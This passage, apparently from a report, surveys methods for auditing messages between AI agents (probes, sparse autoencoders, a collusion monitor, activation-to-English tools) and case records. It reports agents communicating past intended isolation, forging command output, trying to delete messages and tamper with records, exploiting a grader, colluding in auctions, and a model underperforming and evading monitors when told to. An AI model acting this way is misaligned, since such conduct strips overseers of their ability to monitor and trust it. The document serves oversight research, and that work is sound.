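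A probe could also detect whether the answer was correct, most clearly in the middle layers. The signal was equally strong in agents working alone, because the underlying model computes this information anyway. The result is therefore not evidence that the agents were telling one another how far to trust an answer. An auditor who finds a fact in a message should check whether a model working alone also represents it before attributing it to communication.

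*Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to measure what text leaves out. A probe identified the intended concept with 99.4 per cent accuracy from sparse features and 80.4 per cent from text. When one model wrote its state out as text and another processed it, 88 per cent of the original features disappeared and different ones replaced them.

In tests on whole tasks, the latent channel matched text but never beat it, and adding latent features to text didn't help. Wenzel had set out to support the argument for sending vectors, and the earlier figures seem to support it, but Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or entirely represented wording rather than information the task required. So a text log can lack many features without leaving out much of importance.

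Sparse autoencoders can also make a continuous message resemble a code. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) studied Vision Wormhole, a system that lets different vision-language models exchange vectors. Each message had 1,026 positions with 512 numbers each. A sparse autoencoder trained on these messages used only 50 of its 4,096 available features. With four active features per position, the messages took up 1/128 of their original space, and average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 49.85 to 49.77 per cent.

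Each of the 50 features has a strength, stored as a 16-bit number, so the message is still nearly continuous and the features shouldn't be treated as the channel's vocabulary. The compressed version takes 16,416 bytes, or about 131,000 bits, far more than a short code message. Wu and Zhu add that training problems in the autoencoder, rather than anything about the messages, could explain why so few features were active. Much of the compression may not come from the features, because the meaningful content is in only 18 of the 1,026 positions, and sending those at 16-bit precision would take about the same space.

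The researchers ran each accuracy test only once. They also removed features at one position, but measured only how well the autoencoder could rebuild the message afterwards, not how the receiver behaved. An auditor would still have to alter a feature in a real message and observe the receiver before claiming that the feature affects its behavior.

### A monitor for harmful messages

All these methods examine messages after the fact or in a laboratory. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that runs alongside the agents. The framework, Verifiable Latent Alignments, gives each private message and the public action that follows it the same identifier, so an auditor can always match each action to the message that preceded it. It then calculates three scores, using ordinary messages as a baseline.

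The anomaly score measures how far a message is from ordinary messages in the same context. For each number in the vector, the software subtracts the average for ordinary messages, divides by the standard deviation and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares. If two numbers average 0.8 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the message (0.8, 0.5) scores (0² + 2²)/2 = 2, compared with about 1 for ordinary messages.

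The influence score measures how the message changes the receiver's choice. The researchers tested the monitor in simulated auctions where some bidders colluded to keep prices low. Suppose a receiver can bid 100 or 120 credits. Without the message, it gives each bid a probability of 0.5, so its expected bid is 110. With the message, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the expected bid is 102. The score adds this 8-credit drop to five times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities have changed:

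8 + 5 × (0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5)) = 8 + 5 × 0.368 = 9.84

The feature score uses a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary messages. It rises when the autoencoder reconstructs a message badly or when the message activates rare or previously unseen features. Kaur and colleagues use the score to help interpret alerts, not as a standalone detector.

The monitor applies the scores in sequence. A message has to exceed a threshold for anomaly before its influence counts, and a threshold for influence before its features count. Performance is given as AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a random case of collusion above a random harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1:

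| Score | Models from the same family | Models from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly alone | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Influence alone | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Features alone | 0.781 | 0.629 |
| All three added on a logarithmic scale | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| All three in sequence | 0.993 | 0.854 |

The sequence does much better than any single score, but the 0.993 needs several qualifications. It doesn't measure the monitor's accuracy on harmful private messages alone, because in some of the collusion cases the bidders colluded in public text and the private message was harmless.

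The influence score also needs a matched control, meaning the same decision with the message blocked or replaced by an ordinary one. The experiments already included these controls, but an operator of a live system would have to rerun the receiver for each message it wanted to check.

Detection depended heavily on those controls in Kaur and colleagues' test with 25 to 100 bidders. Only private messages counted as collusion, and every bidder was a small Qwen model. Influence alone scored a perfect 1.000 in all eight settings, while anomaly alone scored between 0.500 and 0.667. The vectors themselves gave the monitor little useful information, and detection came mainly from comparing what the receiver did with and without the message, which is another replacement test.

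The researchers prepared the harmful message in advance and told the receiver to expect a private message with strategic intent. So the experiments show that the monitor can detect one known kind of attack that it wasn't trained on, but not that it would detect a convention two agents had developed during ordinary work. Messages that use such a convention might differ less from normal ones.

AUROC doesn't measure the number of false alarms either. Kaur and colleagues set each threshold so that 95 per cent of ordinary messages fall below it. If a platform handles 10,000 ordinary messages a day, about 500 would exceed the anomaly threshold and need a control run. The paper reports a much lighter load, at most 0.202 per cent of all possible sender-receiver pairs with 100 bidders, but it counts only the scheduled messages within the cartel. A real platform wouldn't know in advance which bidders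 were in the cartel.

An operator could use most of this monitor on a code channel. The influence score wouldn't change. A table of how often each code normally appears would replace the anomaly score, and the auditor could count rare codes without a sparse autoencoder.

### Turning vectors into English

Other tools produce text that a person can read, which none of these methods does. They use a language model trained to describe another model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models to take activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. In one example, a model had learned to make a user guess the word "tree" without ever saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the guessing game and the secret word.

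*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the text around an activation and working out the answer from that text. If an auditor asks whether the sender wanted to hold the invoice, the oracle might recover "120 units" and "order for 100" from the vector and infer that holding would be sensible. The auditor would then learn what the sender had processed but not what it had concluded. The paper proposes improving the training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions.

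Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed a tool that doesn't need prepared questions and answers (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One network, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and another, the reconstructor, turns the English back into an activation. The closer the reconstructed activation is to the original, the higher the verbaliser's reward.

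Both networks start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The researchers first train them on summaries of text, since the verbaliser otherwise produces nonsense. Once fully trained, the networks produce reconstructions that account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation between activations. The conversion to English and back loses the rest, so an auditor can't assume that a description is complete.

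The descriptions can help uncover real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

They also tested a description by editing it. When the model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house". An auditor could similarly change "hold" to "pay" in the description of a message and see whether the receiver pays. If the receiver's behavior didn't change, the description might be wrong,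 or the reconstruction might be too rough to affect the receiver.

### Fluent but wrong descriptions

The verbaliser can receive a high reward for false statements. Suppose it describes the message about the invoice as "Hartwell Ltd billed 140 units against an order for 115". The supplier and both numbers are wrong, but the description still includes the fact that a supplier billed for too much. That may be enough for the reconstructor to produce a vector close to the original, and training then does little to correct the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found errors of this kind, where a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. They advise readers to look for general themes and for claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

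*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is in the four verbalisers that Anthropic released for open models. Given only the descriptions, a separate language model picked the true continuation of the original text from ten candidates at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Yet between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

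An unsupported claim may still describe the activation accurately, because the model may have inferred something the text doesn't state. That explanation doesn't apply to the singer's name, which the text states. When Lek and colleagues trained new verbalisers with the same method, a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing got worse as the reconstructions improved. So a better reconstruction score doesn't mean the description is more truthful. Their own training method, which rewards descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

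In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time in the output of a released verbaliser and measured the effect on the reconstruction. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, since the test often missed information that he knew to be in the activation. Still, most of the reconstruction score evidently came from the general topic.

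Dingeto also found that a readable description in ordinary English can contain a private code shared by two networks. In small artificial tasks where he knew all the facts, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed such codes in all five runs with standard training. The verbaliser wrote false sentences, and the reconstructor learned what those particular falsehoods stood for. A separately trained reconstructor could still use the true claims, but not the false wording.

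Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows the description contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a serial number identifies a machine without describing what it does. The reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true, so an auditor needs a check that doesn't depend on the reconstructor.

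An auditor can test a reading by changing the activation and checking whether the reading changes too. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes such a test in a method that ranks candidate phrases by how well they match an activation. The researchers keep the same candidates, swap in a different activation and check that the ranking changes. In the accounts department, the auditor could change the invoice from 120 units to 130 and check whether the description of the new message gives 130 units.

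Probes provide another check, but only for facts the auditor has named in advance. Dingeto found that when a model was trained further, the performance of probes reading it fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still in the activations, and a linear adjustment fitted to activations from before and after the training restored the probes' performance. An auditor would need to make this adjustment after the sender is retrained.

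Dingeto proposes training the model so that chosen facts stay easy for a probe to find. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, new probes detected 64 chosen words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 after this training, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without it, and the model's predictions became only slightly worse. The method requires the developer's cooperation and a list of the facts that matter.

All these language tools were tested on the activations of single models, and they can't simply be applied to every kind of message. A natural language autoencoder works on the hidden states of one layer in one model, so an auditor would have to train a separate one for the last-layer states that Interlat sends, and would need a different design for a key-value cache.

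### Access and computation

The audits differ in what they require from the operator:

| Audit | Access | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Message replacement | Save and replace messages, and rerun the receiver | Seven receiver runs per problem in Zhang and Emu's design |
| Probe | Read messages and know the right answer for each training case | Little, once the messages exist |
| Sparse autoencoder | Read a large set of messages | 50,000 training steps for Wu and Zhu |
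| Verifiable Latent Alignments | Read both models' hidden states and the receiver's score for each action | A control run for each message checked |
| Natural language autoencoder | Read hidden states and copy the model's weights | Joint training of two large networks, then several paragraphs of output per vector |

A small team can run replacement tests. Zhang and Emu used a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Their three runs of 100 GSM8K problems with Qwen3-4B required 2,100 receiver runs, not counting the work of producing the messages. Cheng and colleagues got narrower intervals but needed 10,000 receiver runs for each model and benchmark. All the QASC tests on the diffusion agents took about 13 minutes on more powerful hardware, because the answers were short.

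Access is harder to get than computing time, because an auditor with only a text interface to the receiver can't run any of these audits on continuous messages. With a code channel, the auditor could run the replacement tests without reading or changing hidden states, if the operator let them substitute one list of code numbers for another.

White-box access also affects what an operator can do about a harmful message. In Kaur and colleagues' auctions, instructing the colluding bidders to compete fairly reduced the share of very low bids by 2.0 percentage points. Instructing every agent in the market reduced it by 29.5 points. Rerunning the colluding senders under ordinary instructions and replacing the private messages with harmless ones reduced it by 47.3 points, but required access to the internal states of every bidder in the cartel.

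## Records of AI agents communicating in text

AI agents have exchanged far more messages in text than in vectors or learned codes, so text has the longest record of any discrete channel outside small experiments. Text logs can show how readable messages stay when agents communicate for days, and what investigators can establish from a nearly complete record. None of the cases below includes a matched vector or learned-code channel, so they can't show how either would have performed.

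### New expressions in simulated societies

Emergence, a New York AI company, put agents into simulated worlds where they managed resources, built tools, voted on shared decisions and wrote to one another. The news outlet The Insider, which read the company's full report, describes eight worlds that each started with ten agents. Seven worlds each used models from a single developer, and the eighth used models from different developers. Most of the worlds ran for 16 days.

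Nobody asked the agents to develop a language. Individual agents coined expressions, and others picked them up. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) explains several:

| Expression | Where agents used it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cold read | The mixed world | A check by someone with no stake in the result |
| Clean null | The OpenAI world | A confirmed absence of any signal, which counts as evidence |
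| Name-first | The Claude world | Putting one's own name to a claim |
| Forge-smith | The DeepSeek world | An agent that builds tools for others |

One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", apparently meaning that the paper had improved after three independent reviews. SmarterArticles calls this compression rather than a cipher, because a reader who knows what a cold read is can work out the rest. An auditor with the full log could learn the term from its other uses, since "cold read" appears 1,472 times in the mixed world. Ordinary words give an auditor a starting point that a code number wouldn't, but they can also mislead. For example, an auditor who took "clean null" to mean missing data would get the meaning backwards.

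The Insider reports that 40 per cent of messages in the Gemini world were unintelligible by the study's method, compared with 35 per cent in the OpenAI world and 30 per cent in the Claude world. Language models rated the messages and were instructed to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning of each one, so the figures do not measure how often people tried and failed to understand them. The ratings also depend on how much context a rater gets, because a phrase that is baffling on its own may be clear to someone who has read the previous hundred messages.

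SmarterArticles gives higher figures for the first days of the runs, about 55 per cent for Gemini, 50 for OpenAI and over 40 for Claude, and attributes them to human reviewers. The difference in period doesn't explain the gap, because The Insider describes the messages as becoming harder to understand over time, which should make the early figures lower. The Insider's figures are more credible because it worked from the report itself.

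The ranking of developers is also uncertain, because each had only one world of its own. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, told Mishra in *Emergence CEO Satya Nitta on making AI agents safe for enterprise use* that small differences between such systems compound over days. A second Gemini world might therefore have developed a milder or stronger dialect. Emergence also has a commercial interest, since it offers businesses systems that constrain agents with formal methods. According to SmarterArticles, the write-up hasn't been peer reviewed and Emergence hasn't yet released the full transcripts, so outsiders can't repeat the ratings.

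Agents can repeat an expression often and still be easy to understand. Agents in the Mistral world repeated "ledger remembers who" nearly 5,000 times, as a reminder that the shared record tracks past conduct, and SmarterArticles describes their messages as broadly legible. A monitor that only counted phrases would flag this one without showing whether people could follow the conversation.

The report and The Insider both note that shared jargon isn't by itself evidence of an intent to conceal. Doctors and accountants use jargon because it is quicker. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as agents using more jargon when they expect to be monitored.

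The dialects make old logs harder to interpret. They developed within days, presumably while the models' weights stayed the same. Logs from day 2 and day 15 would therefore list the same model versions, even though the same words might mean different things.

### Pressure to shorten messages

In *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24, linguist Niall Curry suggests that agents may develop their own language to communicate more efficiently and use less computing power. Emergence's worlds provide no test of this explanation, because all the agents lived under similar conditions.

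*GlossoGen* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which language-model agents had to cooperate on a task over 15 rounds with a budget of either 2,000 or 150 characters, the smaller being enough for about two short sentences. The researchers ran each setting ten times and measured how well GPT-2, an older language model trained on English text, could predict the messages. Messages under the larger budget stayed closer to English, since the agents had no need to depart from it.

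Under the tight budget, messages from the most successful runs contained more than abbreviations. *GlossoGen* reports signs of a systematic language that outsiders can't readily understand, and argues that most people would need considerable time and context to decode it. The GPT-2 measure alone doesn't show that the messages are hard to decode, because GPT-2 would also assign a low probability to a string of airport codes, which any travel agent could read. Still, the comparison supports Curry's explanation. It also suggests that a cap on message length, which limits hidden content, can make agents' messages less like English.

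Training can have the same effect. SmarterArticles describes a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two agents learned to negotiate. The training did not reward grammatical English, and the agents' messages degenerated into repetitive strings. The researchers then changed the training to keep the output humanlike, so in this case they could restore readability once they noticed the problem. Press reports wrongly described a panicked shutdown of a secret language.

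### The record of the July message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate during a test in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit research group METR, examines the record the agents left. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

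The agents posted messages by creating directories in a shared software cache and using the directory names as text. They sent over 70,000 messages and files this way by 13 July. The copy of the board also includes some later activity, and METR sorted its 1.2 million entries by type:

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Fragments of 5,855 files | 1,048,169 |
| Ideas and information | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
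| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Not categorised | 81,751 |

About 87 per cent of the entries in this text record were fragments of files, most of them encoded as strings that no person could read. METR could still decode 4,489 of the files because the agents mainly used base64, a public standard for writing any file as ordinary characters. Unlike a learned codebook, base64 has a decoding table that is available to everyone. But the investigators ran or inspected far fewer files than they decoded.

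At first METR wasn't sure that each name on the board belonged to a single agent, but with the fuller set of transcripts, the investigators could trace virtually any message to its author. They picked 100 messages at random, searched for the actions that had produced them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

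Investigators could also use the agents' reasoning to trace how a convention spread. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created one. Its reasoning shows that it had noticed the board was overcrowded and considered the idea new, so METR believes it invented the mailbox independently. Later, a third agent inspected another agent's mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention, and made its own. With only the messages, a reader would have seen three mailboxes appear in order and might have concluded that each agent had copied the previous one.

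Even a simple timeline can reveal an exploit that a final score would not. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, summarises a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. After 57 minutes, when the agents had correctly solved 37, one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library of knowledge, and within 27 minutes the agents had apparently solved the other 34, for a perfect final score.

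### What the investigators could not settle

METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. The first one on the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The prefix "zz" put messages at the top of the list, "PHASEONE" came from the name of the program in the sender's task, and "ARV010841" identified a bug in it. "No consumer" meant that no other part of the program used the bug's output. The investigators knew this from the sender's reasoning and task.

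The investigators initially took "PHASEONE", which appeared elsewhere on the board, for a stage of a joint project, and later learned that it was an agent's name. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models with the same or similar tasks. If so, part of the meaning depended on knowledge that the agents shared and the investigators lacked, as in the earlier example of two models that use the invoice number as a key.

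The record also had gaps. The agents used other message boards and passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication through the cache system. METR's understanding is consistent with that estimate, though METR didn't check the figure carefully. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Agents also tried to delete messages, and METR saw no attempt succeed but couldn't rule out that some did.

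Some of the transcripts were false in places because agents had developed a method for showing one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain clear evidence of its use. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to detect. Messages between agents could also carry the wrong name. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages by 13 July.

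These gaps would matter just as much if the agents used learned codes, because agents with a narrow official channel could still leave each other notes in the cache. The Insider reports a separate case in which researchers linked more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki to autonomous agents. When a moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backups and told one another where to continue.

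The remaining obstacle was volume, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find patterns and pick out passages for people to check. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing. The same model had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. Their conclusions therefore depended partly on analysis from software they didn't fully trust, even though the transcripts were readable.

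### The case for readable reasoning

The mailbox and "PHASEONE" examples show how much METR depended on the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself while it works on a problem. A chain of thought carries intermediate results to later steps of the same model's computation, not to another model. But it can show why the model sent a message, or what it did with one it received.

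*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the argument for keeping the notes a model writes while reasoning readable. A model can do only so much computation before it has to pick the next token, so on a hard problem it writes down a partial result and continues with that as new input. As long as the model needs these notes and writes them in ordinary language, developers can read part of its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity for safety and urged developers to study how to preserve it.

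At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's transcripts clearly wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, but they discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, which they showed no interest in disguising. METR isn't sure why. One explanation it suggests is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Agents trained under a different policy might be less candid.

A chain of thought is an incomplete record of what a model computes, and a model may solve an easy problem without writing anything down. A chain of thought can also become harder to read. In *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026), MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas says that illegible notes may work best for a model trained to use less power or fewer steps. The agents in *GlossoGen* departed from English under a similar pressure. Chris Painter, who helps lead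 METR, fears that an investigator will one day open a transcript and find "numbers everywhere".

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 this became a public dispute about GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. The dispute concerns reasoning inside one model, so it isn't evidence about any channel between models. One part of it is based on a press report about the model's architecture, and the other on OpenAI's own tests of how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought.

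*The Information* reported on the architecture, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. According to Hashim, the source described a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model runs its hidden states through the same layers more than once before it picks a token. If a model has 50 layers and runs them twice, each token gets 100 layers of computation. The model can then do more computation between written notes, so it may write fewer of them. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the METR investigation, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

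Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. GPT-4 could do little in a single step, so if he is right, Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny the use of recurrence, and that OpenAI gave no further detail when asked. Some critics still objected because they think no company should weaken monitoring, even slightly, to improve performance. Gizmodo points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper.

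OpenAI's statements about monitoring don't depend on the anonymous source. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast, a news site, reports the measure of control as 60.9 per cent, up from 16.1, though it also presents the reported architecture as fact. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, Astra's official safety documentation, as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability across most output lengths.

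The most worrying results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, where the model can leave out the incriminating step.

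OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, if the monitor that raised those flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor. A week after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

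Pachocki's figure concerns how much the model can compute between notes, whereas OpenAI's tests concern what a monitor can learn from the notes, so the figure doesn't settle the matter. The tests also don't show that recurrence caused the decline. According to Eadicicco, OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has more control over its chain of thought, and has written that it would lose confidence in its ability to detect misaligned behaviour if the trend continued. OpenAI's safety overview concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the written reasoning, which would include tools for reading a model's internal states.
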